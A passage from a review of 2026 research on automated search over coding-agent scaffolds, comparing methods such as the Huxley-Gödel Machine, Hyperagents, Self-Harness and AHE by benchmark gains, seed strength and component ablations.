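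The DGM depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for a DGM search and 0.44 for a SICA search, and on Polyglot it was 0.38 and 0.27. An agent's score is therefore a poor guide to how well its descendants will score. This doesn't show that it is an equally poor guide to the agent's skill at improving agents, because a high scorer has less room to improve and an agent with many children has more chances to produce a good one.

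Their own search, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent by its whole family. If S is the number of tasks that the agent and all its descendants have solved, and F the number they have failed, the estimate of the agent's promise is

S / (S + F).

Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks, but its two children solved only 2 of 10 each. Agent B solved 4 of 10, and its children solved 6 and 5. HGM would tend to choose B as the next parent, even though A's own score is higher, because B and its children solved 15 out of 30 in total, while A and its children solved 10. HGM adds some randomness so that agents with few results are still chosen sometimes. It also assigns test tasks one at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

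Wang and colleagues ran the three methods from the same seed agent, with GPT-5 writing the edits, GPT-5 mini solving the tasks and a limit of 800 task attempts. The seed agent solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. HGM reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, although SICA ran into repeated errors before it had used half its allowed attempts. HGM solved only two more tasks than the DGM, a lead that another run could easily reverse. The difference in computation is clearer, since HGM used 517 CPU-hours and the DGM used 1,231. On Polyglot, with open-weight Qwen models, the score rose from 20.3% to 30.5% with HGM and to 27.1% with the DGM.

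In this rerun, the DGM gained 13 points on SWE-bench, less than half of its original 30. The rerun had a smaller budget, and newer models made its seed agent twice as good.

A larger HGM run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 task attempts. It raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%, above every hand-built agent on the leaderboard that used the same model. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, an overlapping set of 300 tasks. On the 207 tasks that the search had not used, the HGM agent solved 40.1% and its seed 34.8%, a gain of about 5 points. SWE-agent, a leading hand-built scaffold, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the HGM agent.

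These comparisons are between ways of choosing parents and scheduling tests. The HGM, the DGM and SICA all let agents edit their successors, and no run used a fixed editor, so the comparisons don't measure how much letting the editor change contributed.

### Letting agents change how they edit

Even the DGM can edit only part of its editing procedure. An agent can improve the tools it uses to carry out a change, but o1 always chooses what to change, using a hand-written prompt. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that step editable too. Each of its agents is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which rewrites both. The first meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code. The meta agents cannot change the scoring, the tasks, the model or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

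They ran each method five times and report medians. On the full Polyglot benchmark, with the same models and number of iterations as the DGM, their system rose from 8.4% to 26.7% (95% interval 23.1% to 28.0%). The DGM had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains are similar, so making the whole procedure editable brought no clear advantage in coding, although the new system achieved its gain without the DGM's hand-written advice on improving coding agents.

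The differences were larger outside coding. In one task, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In another, it writes reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behavior during training. The table shows scores on held-out tasks.

| Search | Paper decisions (share correct) | Robot rewards (score) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the seed agent) | 0.0 | 0.060 |
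| Fixed editor | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with hand-adapted instructions | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Editable editing procedure | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The seed scored zero on questions with two possible answers, much worse than guessing, because its answers were not in the required format. After 100 iterations, the median run with a fixed editor still scored zero. This control isolates the benefit of editing the editor, but only relative to an editor that barely worked. The fully editable system also had a higher median than the hand-adapted DGM, a stronger baseline, on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. An editable procedure may therefore mainly save people the work of writing good editing instructions for each new kind of task.

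Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the editor's value most cleanly, by transferring the two parts of a finished agent, the editor and the task agent, separately. They took agents developed on paper decisions and robot rewards and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each search ran for 50 iterations with its editor fixed. With the original editor and the original task agent, the median gain in grading accuracy was 0.0. Transferring only the developed task agent gave a gain of 0.100, transferring only the developed editor gave 0.620, and transferring both gave 0.630. The earlier search had thus produced a much better editor, which was useful even while frozen. Its additions included a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked.

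The advantage shrank when the search ran longer. After 200 iterations in which the editor could keep changing, agents that began with the earlier improvements reached 0.640 and agents that began from scratch reached 0.610, not a significant difference. The seed agent again scored zero at first because it didn't produce the right output format, so most of the improvement in grading also came from the lowest part of the scale. When the search instead started from the hand-built grader ProofAutoGrader and used an already developed editor, 200 iterations raised accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

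## How large are the gains with 2026 models?

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained its 30 points with a 2024 model and a seed scaffold that could edit files only by replacing them whole. Newer models write better code, which should make them better at editing scaffolds, but they may also need less help from a scaffold. Results from 2026 range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of almost 50. All of them come from developer-time search, and the researchers scored each scaffold after it had stopped changing.

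### Large gains from minimal seeds

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), from Google, started with a 142-line Python seed scaffold that let Gemini 3.8 Flash run shell commands and view and edit files for at most 12 turns. The agent solved 2 of 40 held-out SWE-bench Lite tasks (5.0%). In most runs it spent all 12 turns rereading large files, and in the rest it declared itself finished without changing anything.

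A separate model, Gemini 4 Carbon, wrote the edits, so this is not self-editing, despite the paper's title. The seed has four modules, which handle context, control, tools and final checks. In the gated version of the search, the editor read the logs of 12 development tasks and changed one module at a time. A gate tested each change on those tasks and on 8 validation tasks. It rejected changes that lowered the validation score, contained code that never ran, or raised token use above 110,000 per task.

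Three of the four changes passed the gate. One shortened old tool output, another let the agent view part of a file, and the third stopped the agent from finishing until its edited files compiled and a test succeeded. The fourth change, which raised the turn limit from 12 to 18, failed. It had improved the development score but lowered the validation score.

The gated scaffold solved 16 of the 40 held-out tasks (40.0%). When the editor could rewrite all four modules at once, without a gate, the new scaffold solved 17 (42.5%). One task is too small a difference to rank the two methods, but the free rewrite used about 452,000 tokens per task, compared with 47,000 for the gated scaffold and 115,000 for the seed. The free rewrite also raised the turn limit to 28. Shah and Kathrotia did not test the seed with that limit, so longer runs alone may explain part of the free rewrite's gain. Because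 the gated scaffold used about 68,000 fewer tokens per task than the seed, in fewer than 100 tasks it would save as many tokens as the search's 100 trial runs used.

The seed scaffold, rather than the model, limited the agent's score. The stronger Gemini 4 Argon solved only 10.0% of the tasks in the same seed scaffold, but 37.5% in the gated scaffold and 30.0% in the free rewrite. Even so, 40% is not a high score. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments, the hand-built SWE-agent solved 39.6% of a different selection of SWE-bench Lite tasks with the older GPT-5 mini. This rough comparison suggests that the search fixed a bad scaffold but did not produce an exceptional one.

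In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each model edited its own scaffold. The seed was again minimal, with a short prompt and the standard file and shell tools of DeepAgent, a software kit for building agents. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the agent on one set of tasks and group its failures by cause.
2. Show these groups to the same model, running in the current scaffold, and ask it for several small, distinct edits.
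3. Test each edit on those tasks and on a second set, whose logs the model never sees.
4. Accept an edit if neither score falls and at least one rises, then merge the accepted edits.

On the second set of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, MiniMax M2.5 rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 23.8% to 38.1%, and GLM-5 from 42.9% to 57.1%. Zhang and colleagues call this set held-out, but they used its scores to choose which edits to keep, so selection noise has probably raised the scores. The set is also small. The percentages correspond to 21 tasks with two attempts each, so MiniMax's 21-point gain is nine more successes in 42 attempts.

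The next table combines both sets and shows the success rate, in percent, before and after the search. AppWorld tests an agent on everyday tasks done through the APIs of several apps.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiniMax M2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 (64 tasks) | 18.0 → 36.7 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.1 → 57.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | 19.5 → 41.5 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 52.0 → 55.5 |
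| AppWorld (180 tasks) | 22.5 → 52.2 | 48.6 → 58.9 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

Scores on both sets of tasks improved in all nine combinations, but this consistency is limited evidence that the edits help, because the acceptance rule rejects any edit that lowers either measured score. The size of the gains is more informative. Several are too large to be mainly luck, especially GLM-5's 41 points on AppWorld, but GLM-5's gain on the second set of SWE-bench tasks was one more successful attempt out of 66.

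### Smaller gains from mature seeds

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger editor, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The editor can read a folder containing the code, scores and full logs of every scaffold tried so far. It searches this folder with ordinary commands, chooses which earlier version to build on, and writes new candidates. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds. In a text classification task, the best scaffold scored 56.7% on the examples used during the search when the editor could read the logs, but only 41.3% when it saw just the code and scores.

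On Terminal-Bench 2, the search started from two hand-built agents, Terminus 2 and the stronger Terminus-KIRA. With Opus 4.6, Terminus-KIRA solved 74.7% of the tasks and the best scaffold from the search solved 76.4%, a difference of one or two tasks out of 89. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, the score rose from 33.7% to 37.6%. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score, so these small gains are probably somewhat inflated. The public leaderboard listed another hand-built agent, ForgeCode, at 81.8% with Opus 4.6, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its published code.

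The other two experiments had held-out tests. In text classification, the scaffold receives labelled examples one at a time and decides what to keep for later. The scaffold found by the search averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. Most of the gain came from one of the three datasets, predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On olympiad mathematics, a method found by the search for retrieving similar solved problems added 4.7 points on average across five models. Ordinary keyword retrieval added 3.4, so the search improved on it by only 1.3 points.

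Other searches from strong starting points have gained somewhat more. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), or AHE, reports a rise from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2. *DarwinX*, which keeps a population of scaffolds and combines the successful ones, went from 75.5% to 83.2% on the updated Terminal-Bench 2.1 with GPT-5.5. Its final score was 7.7 points above its starting scaffold but only 0.1 above OpenAI's hand-built Codex, which scored 83.1%. On 41 held-out tasks from another benchmark, TerminalWorld, DarwinX rose from 61.0% to 68.3%, solving three more tasks than its starting scaffold and one more than Claude Code.

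### Sixteen searches under the same conditions

These studies differ in so many ways that their gains are hard to compare. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, therefore ran four published methods under common conditions, all with GPT-5.4:

- AHE diagnoses each task's failures and makes one testable change at a time.
- HyperAgents, the system with the editable editing procedure, can also revise parts of the search.
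- A-Evolve turns lessons from the agent's logs into reusable guidance and code.
- GEPA reflects on selected attempts and keeps candidates that are best on particular tasks.

Wang and colleagues started each method from two seed scaffolds, MiniSWE and Codex. The editor could change any part of MiniSWE, a small hand-written coding agent, but only the outer layer of Codex, such as prompts, settings and external control code. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2 and from τ³-Banking, which tests customer service for a bank. Each search lasted 20 generations, and the researchers then ran the seed and the final agent eight times on every task. The table shows the change in average success rate, in percentage points, with the seed's score in the column heading.

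| Method | Banking, MiniSWE (27.4%) | Banking, Codex (30.3%) | Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE (65.9%) | Terminal-Bench 2, Codex (69.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | +5.4 | +5.9 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| HyperAgents | +5.2 | +6.6 | +1.8 | +2.7 |
| A-Evolve | −1.2 | −2.2 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| GEPA | +0.8 | −0.8 | +2.7 | −1.8 |

Eleven of the sixteen agents improved, and the average change was 2 points. AHE and HyperAgents raised scores by about 4 points on average, while the other two methods averaged close to zero. Changes of a point or two could easily be chance, since the standard deviation of scores between passes was roughly 2 to 5 points.

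These averages include the tasks that guided the search. On the test tasks, which were not used in it, ten of the sixteen agents improved. The average gain on the test tasks works out to about 1 point on banking and 2 points on Terminal-Bench 2. Neither figure is precise, because banking had only 27 test tasks and Terminal-Bench 2 only 20.

All sixteen agents gained some tasks and lost others. In eight attempts at each task, for example, HyperAgents with MiniSWE solved 13 banking tasks that the seed had never solved, but never solved 10 that the seed had. Some of this turnover is probably luck. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, so two sets of runs with the same agent would also appear to gain and lose tasks. But Wang and colleagues also found real changes in behaviour in the logs, including agents that preserved the files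 they needed more reliably and others that stopped too early.

Each search cost between about $720 and $2,370. Of the eleven agents that improved, eight also cost more per attempt than their seeds. For example, HyperAgents with Codex cost 25% more on Terminal-Bench 2 and gained 2.7 points. The three cheaper agents all used MiniSWE on Terminal-Bench 2. The best of them, found by AHE, gained 4.4 points and saved about 14 cents per attempt. The savings alone would cover the $853 search after some 6,200 attempts.

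Little of the improvement carried over to other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested the banking agents on τ²-bench, a related set of customer-service tasks, and the Terminal-Bench agents on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. Seven of the sixteen agents had a higher average success rate than their seeds, and nine had a lower one. The changes ranged from −2.3 to +3.1 points and averaged almost exactly zero.

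They also examined why the searches gained so little. One problem was the choice of parent. When each final agent produced three successors by the same procedure, the highest-scoring agent's successors did not improve most in any of the four groups. The Huxley-Gödel Machine study had found a similarly weak link between an agent's own score and its descendants' scores.

Shah and Kathrotia's gate kept costs down, but a strict gate can also discard useful changes. The methods' original rules for accepting candidates kept the best one in 15 of 16 cases. A stricter rule, which required a higher average score and very few losses, kept it in only 6.

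Specific edits helped more than general advice. When Wang and colleagues added individual parts of eight finished scaffolds to the seed, 15 of 16 parts beat a generic reminder to do things like check tools and verify results. The reminder alone lowered Codex's Terminal-Bench score from 69.9% to 65.7%.

Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the four methods, which others invented, inside a common framework, and a different implementation might have done better. After studying these runs, they designed their own method, AGE, which gained between 3.5 and 7.9 points and came first in all four settings. They tested AGE on the same benchmarks they had used to diagnose the older methods, so its lead is weaker evidence than a lead on new benchmarks would be.

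### Re-runs by a competitor

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, also re-ran older methods, as baselines for their own system, RuHarness. It keeps a changing list of the agent's weaknesses and uses it to guide the edits. All methods started from the same DeepAgent scaffold and had matching numbers of rounds and candidates. The tests covered five kinds of work, with separate tasks for the search, the choice of a winner and the final score. Averaged over the five, the held-out success rates were as follows:

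| Method | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (the seed agent) | 44.2 | 24.5 |
| Self-Harness | 48.3 | 32.7 |
| AHE | 49.2 | 29.1 |
| Meta-Harness | 46.5 | 31.1 |
| RuHarness | 53.7 | 38.0 |

The three older methods gained between 2 and 8 points. RuHarness gained 9.5 and 13.5, but its developers had more reason to tune it carefully than to tune its rivals. Meta-Harness was at a particular disadvantage because the small model that did the tasks here also had to write the edits, whereas Lee and colleagues had used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 as the editor.

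Chen and colleagues repeated two of these comparisons with three random seeds, without changing the seed agent. In office work with Qwen, the average held-out gain was 3.3 points for Self-Harness, 9.3 for AHE, zero for Meta-Harness and 12.0 for RuHarness. In software engineering with GLM, the average gains were 13.9, 8.3, 6.5 and 20.4 points, in the same order. RuHarness gained the most in both, while AHE beat Self-Harness only in office work. The standard deviations between runs were 1.6 to 3.2 points, so Self-Harness's 3.3-point gain in office work is uncertain.

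Gains on the tasks used to develop a scaffold also don't always carry over to other tasks. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested models on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and found that scores on development tasks could rise while scores on held-out tasks fell. Of 18 final scaffolds that had become cheaper to run, only five gained more than 5 points on held-out tasks. For some of the same models, scaffolds developed with human guidance had done better. *RRSI* (2026), a method that limits edits to discourage overfitting, gained up to 14.1 points on the tasks used in its search but at most 4.7 on other benchmarks.

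### Does a weak seed explain a large gain?

The results suggest that agents gain tens of points when they start from a minimal scaffold and only a few when they start from a mature one. The next table lists some of these results in order of starting score.

| Search | Benchmark | Seed's score (%) | Gain (points) | Were the scored tasks held out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Kathrotia, 142-line seed | SWE-bench Lite | 5.0 | +35.0 | Yes |
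| Self-Harness, Qwen3.5, minimal seed | Terminal-Bench 2 | 23.8 | +14.3 | No, they decided which edits survived |
| Chen and colleagues' re-runs, GLM-4.7-Flash | Five kinds of work | 24.5 | +4.6 to +8.2 | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, MiniSWE | τ³-Banking | 27.4 | −1.2 to +5.4 | Partly |
| Wang and colleagues, Codex | τ³-Banking | 30.3 | −2.2 to +6.6 | Partly |
| Meta-Harness, Haiku 4.5, Terminus-KIRA | Terminal-Bench 2 | 33.7 | +3.9 | No |
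| Self-Harness, MiniMax M2.5, minimal seed | Terminal-Bench 2 | 40.5 | +21.4 | No, they decided which edits survived |
| Chen and colleagues' re-runs, Qwen3.5 | Five kinds of work | 44.2 | +2.3 to +5.0 | Yes |
| DarwinX, Opus 4.8 | TerminalWorld | 61.0 | +7.3 | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, MiniSWE | Terminal-Bench 2 | 65.9 | +1.8 to +4.4 | Partly |
| Wang and colleagues, Codex | Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.9 | −2.0 to +2.7 | Partly |
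| Meta-Harness, Opus 4.6, Terminus-KIRA | Terminal-Bench 2 | 74.7 | +1.7 | No |

The starting score alone predicts the gain poorly. Codex solved only 30% of the banking tasks, yet the four older methods added at most 6.6 points and AGE added only 7.9. MiniMax started at 40.5% in a minimal scaffold and gained 21 points. A score can be low because the scaffold prevents the model from using abilities it already has, as in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, and a search can often fix that. Editing the scaffold helps much less when the tasks are hard for the model in any scaffold.

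A short, simple seed can be good. MiniSWE is a small agent, but it scored within 4 points of Codex on Terminal-Bench 2, and searches that started from it gained little. A "mature" seed is therefore best understood as one from which engineers have already removed the obvious obstacles for that kind of task.

The same method with the same model can produce very different gains from different starting points. Two experiments tested Self-Harness with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and DeepAgent. In its developers' experiment, Self-Harness raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 22 points, from 19.5%. In Chen and colleagues' re-run, it raised the score on 36 held-out software engineering tasks from 50.0% to 55.6%, a gain of two tasks. The tasks also differed, and only the re-run used a true held-out test, so the higher starting score may not explain the whole difference in gains.

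The grading experiment in *Hyperagents* is a closer test, because one team ran it on a single kind of task. The search gained about 60 points when it started from a seed that scored zero and only 4 when it started from a good hand-built grader, but the final scores were similar.

DarwinX is the clearest exception among the higher starting scores. On WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of tasks on websites, it rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, even after its developers had checked every run for invalid successes. Its other three gains were between 3.4 and 7.7 points, so this result accounts for most of its reported average gain of 17 points. The starting scaffold may have been poorly suited to websites, but the result shows that large gains are still possible with recent models.

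Besides seed strength, the studies differed in their budgets, their benchmarks, and the models that did the tasks and wrote the edits. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) found that newer models generally make better editors, and some researchers tested on the same tasks they had used in the search. A stronger editor and testing on the search tasks would both tend to increase the measured gain. Meta-Harness had both advantages but gained only 1.7 points starting from Terminus-KIRA, a strong seed, while Shah and Kathrotia gained 35 points on held-out tasks starting from a weak one. Those two differences therefore cannot explain why the weak seed gained so much more, and seed quality remains the most likely reason.

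## Which parts of an edited scaffold produce the gain?

A developer could freeze only part of a scaffold, for example by fixing the agent's instructions and leaving its tools open to editing, or the other way round. How much of the gain would be lost depends on which edits produce it. A search usually changes several parts and produces one score for the result, so separating their effects takes further experiments.

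### Five kinds of edit

- Tools and their interfaces determine which actions the model can request and how the results look. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tool for viewing a range of lines belongs here.
- Control flow is the code that settles when to call the model, whether to retry, how many attempts to make and what to check before the agent may finish. Many developers call code of this sort middleware, because it runs between the model and its tools.
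- Context and memory management governs what the model reads, such as how much old tool output stays in the prompt and which lessons from earlier tasks go into it. Some scaffolds also store "skills", written procedures that they load only when a task needs them.
- The system prompt contains standing instructions on how to work.
- The goal statement sets out what the agent should achieve and within what limits. It may be a line or two of the system prompt, or it may arrive with each task.

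An editor can implement the same idea in different parts of a scaffold. To make an agent run tests before it finishes, the editor can put the instruction in the prompt, store it as a lesson in memory, or write code that keeps the task open until a test has run. The first two only advise the model, while the code enforces the rule. An experiment that traces a gain to memory therefore shows where a useful edit was made, but the same edit might have worked elsewhere.

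*Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE) splits the scaffold into seven types of file, *Harness^2* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses eight, and *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) uses four: prompt, workflow hooks, lessons and tools. None of them lists the goal separately.

### How an ablation assigns credit

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an ablation as removing one component and repeating the evaluation with everything else unchanged. Researchers also add one edited component to the seed scaffold, or replace a component with a plain version of the same kind. These tests can give different results because components interact.

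Suppose a search adds a tool for running tests and a rule that makes the agent review its work before finishing.

| Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Seed | 40% |
| Seed + test tool | 50% |
| Seed + review rule | 48% |
| Seed + both | 52% |

Adding only the tool to the seed scaffold gains 10 points, and adding only the rule gains 8. These sum to 18, but adding both gains only 12. Removing the tool from the finished scaffold loses 4 points (52 − 48) and removing the rule loses 2 (52 − 50), for a sum of 6. Both parts catch many of the same mistakes, so each adds much less when the other is already present.

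One fair way to split the gain is to average each part's contribution over every possible order of adding the parts. Here the tool's share is (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 points and the rule's is (8 + 2) / 2 = 5, which add up to the total gain of 12. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Calculating it for four parts requires testing 16 scaffolds, but most studies test only one part at a time.

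Components can also depend on each other. If the tool and the rule gained 12 points together but nothing alone, adding them one at a time would make both seem useless, and removing them one at a time would make each seem responsible for all 12 points.

Replacing a component with a generic version tests whether its content matters or only its presence. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) replaced its detailed procedure for updating the agent's memory with a generic one and kept the memory in place. The average score fell from 83.1 to 73.4. Switching the memory off lowered the score less, to 77.3.

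Ablations show which component produces a gain, but not why. A retry loop, for instance, may help only because it uses more computation. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) therefore divides gains by source instead of by component, into overfitting, test-time scaling and improvements that generalise.

### The ablation in Agentic Harness Engineering

AHE's gain on Terminal-Bench 2, from 69.7% to 77.0%, came from a single search of ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. The seed had a short prompt and one tool, a shell. GPT-5.4 did the tasks, analysed the failures and wrote the edits, in three separate roles. Each round has four steps:

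1. The agent attempts all 89 tasks twice.
2. From the second round on, the program compares the results with the predictions the editor made for its last edits, and undoes edits that did not work.
3. An analysing agent reads the logs and writes a report on each task, with the cause of any failure, and an overview of them all.
4. The editor reads the reports and changes the scaffold's files. For every edit it records the evidence, the supposed cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break.

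These records show that the editor was better at predicting which tasks its edits would fix than which they would break. About 34% of the tasks it expected to fix did get fixed, five times the rate of random guessing. Only 12% of the tasks it flagged as at risk went on to fail, about twice the random rate.

The gain came almost entirely from the 55 medium-difficulty tasks, where the success rate rose from 78.2% to 88.2%. On the 30 hard tasks, it rose from 51.7% to 53.3%, still below Codex's 56.7%.

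To locate the gain, the AHE team put one component of the finished scaffold at a time into the seed:

| Scaffold | Success rate (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 69.7 | |
| Seed + memory | 75.3 | +5.6 |
| Seed + tools | 73.0 | +3.3 |
| Seed + middleware | 71.9 | +2.2 |
| Seed + system prompt | 67.4 | −2.3 |
| All four | 77.0 | +7.3 |

The memory consists of 12 lessons about boundary cases, such as leaving a margin when a task sets a performance target. The tool component is a 1,364-line shell that also displays hints from files near each command. The middleware forces one last check, modelled on the benchmark's own evaluation, before the agent can finish. The system prompt contains 79 lines of general rules for how to work.

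The gains from the three positive changes add up to 11.1 points, more than the full scaffold gained. AHE attributes this to the memory, the middleware and the prompt all pushing the agent towards the same final verification, so that together they waste turns on repeated checks. On hard tasks, the agent reached 63.3% with the memory alone, 10 points more than with the full scaffold.

AHE concludes that the gain comes from tools, middleware and memory, not from the system prompt. The evidence for ruling out the prompt is thin. The 2.3-point loss attributed to it amounts to two tasks out of 89, which is within the variation between passes that Wang and colleagues measured. The test also put the prompt at a disadvantage, because its rules partly depend on the other three components. A fairer test would also have removed the prompt from the finished scaffold, but the ablation did not include that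 case.

The ablation does not show that only code helps, because the memory is also text, and the largest single gain came from a dozen written lessons. It may just show that specific lessons help more than general advice, which would agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that individual scaffold parts nearly always beat a generic reminder.

The AHE team then froze the scaffold and tested it on another benchmark and with other models. On SWE-bench Verified, the frozen scaffold solved 75.6% of the tasks and the seed 75.2%, a difference of two tasks out of 500, but the frozen scaffold used 12% fewer tokens. The gains were larger with other models on Terminal-Bench 2: 10.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 6.3 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4 gained 2.3 points at both a lower and a higher reasoning setting than the search used. The Terminal-Bench 2 runs used the same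 89 tasks as the search, so they are evidence of transfer to new models but not to new tasks.

*HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) re-ran AHE with a proper split of SWE-bench Verified, using 50 tasks for the search and the other 450 for the test. AHE raised the held-out score from 51.6% to 54.7%, and the paper's own method reached 60.4%. That method edits the code parts of the scaffold (tools, middleware and sub-agents) in one copy and the text parts (prompt, tool descriptions, skills and memory) in another, then merges the useful edits. Without the separate copies and the merge, the held-out score was 55.8%, though the score on the search tasks was the same. This is further evidence that edits to different components can interfere with each other, but it doesn't show which kind of edit contributed more.

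### Do other ablations agree?

Two other studies from 2026 each tested several components of one edited scaffold. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the scaffold around Gemini 3.5 Flash on office, web and coding tasks, then removed groups of components from it. *RSIV-Harness* added components one at a time to the seed scaffold of an agent that turns requests into charts. Its scores measure how closely a chart's structure matches that of a reference chart. The table gives each component's contribution in points.

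| Component | AHE (added to seed) | *RSIV-Harness* (added to seed) | Xu and colleagues (removed from result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | −2.3 | +29.7 | 1.5 lost |
| Tools or scripts | +3.3 | +25.2 | 3.7 lost |
| Middleware | +2.2 | +31.0 | not tested |
| Memory | +5.6 | +26.2 | not tested separately |
| Skills | not tested | +28.0 | 5.3 lost |
| Whole scaffold | +7.3 | +34.0 | 8.4 gained |

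In the chart study, each edited component alone recovered at least 74% of the gain. The edited prompt alone recovered 87%, the clearest recent case in which rewriting instructions was nearly enough. The similar effect of five separate edits suggests that the seed scaffold had a simple fault that any of them could fix. The same model scored 41.5 in the seed scaffold but 52.2 with a single prompt and no tools. It scored 75.5 in the finished scaffold, but was no better at retrieving the right data for the chart than with the single prompt (31.5% against 31.9%).

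Xu and colleagues' results are closer to AHE's. Removing the skills lowered scores the most, and removing all the prompt-related files lowered them the least. The most important component also varied by type of work. In office tasks, removing the scripts lowered the score by 7.4 points, compared with only 0.3 for the prompt files.

Small models seem to benefit from memory and tools as well. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed components from scaffolds for models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. With the smaller model, removing three tools that the search had invented lowered the held-out score by 0.090, and removing the file of lessons lowered it by 0.120. Most of the code that enforced rules made no measurable difference. In the larger model's scaffold, a ledger and a file of lessons depended on each other. Together they raised the held-out score by 0.092 over the bare model.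 Removing the lessons lowered the score by 0.076, which left the ledger alone doing about as well as the bare model. Removing the ledger, along with the controls that rely on it, lowered the score by 0.145, more than the whole gain, so the lessons may have done harm without the ledger.

New tools are not always useful, though. The searches in *CoTrace* (2026) proposed 216 sets of changes that included a new tool, and the acceptance rule rejected all of them. Frequent use does not prove that a tool helps, either. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 played the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and used its self-written tools 132 times per game and its memory 20 times, but a single lesson from memory can change the course of an entire game.

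Stored knowledge is the most consistent contributor across these studies, and it matters especially when part of the environment is hidden. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), actions have side effects that the tools' responses do not reveal. The scaffold, called E-Ledger, verifies and stores rules about these effects that even good general instructions could not have supplied. Without the stored rules, the completion rate fell from 80% to 55%.

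### Minimal and elaborate scaffolds around the same model

If edits to tools and control flow raised a current model's score by many points, elaborate hand-built scaffolds should clearly beat minimal ones. The usual minimal agent in such comparisons is mini-SWE-agent. *ProgramBench* (2026) describes it as having no custom tools. The model issues one shell command per turn, and the program executes it.

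*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. The models ran in mini-SWE-agent and in two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, that add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and, in brackets, how many of the 51 hardest were solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
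|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 (43) | 96.6 (44) | 96.4 (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 (45) | 96.0 (41) | 97.7 (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9 (29) | 84.1 (21) | 91.6 (32) |

OpenCode beat the minimal agent, mini-SWE-agent, by less than 2 points with every model, and Pi did worse than mini-SWE-agent with two of the three. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. The benchmark is nearly solved, which leaves little room for any scaffold to help, but even on the hardest tasks, OpenCode and Pi each solved at most three more tasks than mini-SWE-agent. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

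Other comparisons of small and larger scaffolds have mixed results. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) averaged results from four models over repeated runs. On its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent solved 89.1% and OpenCode 81.2%, but on its tasks from SWE-bench Pro, mini-SWE-agent solved 76.4% and OpenCode 79.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2, AHE's shell-only seed scored 69.7%, which was 2 points below Codex but far above OpenCode's 47.2%. On a single software task in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), two small scaffolds cost between a fifth and a twenty-eighth as much as five general-purpose ones, and failed less often.

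*Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that success rises steeply with the first few tools and then levels off, after which further work on a scaffold mainly improves safety and convenience. It presents this as an intuition, but the comparisons above fit the claim.

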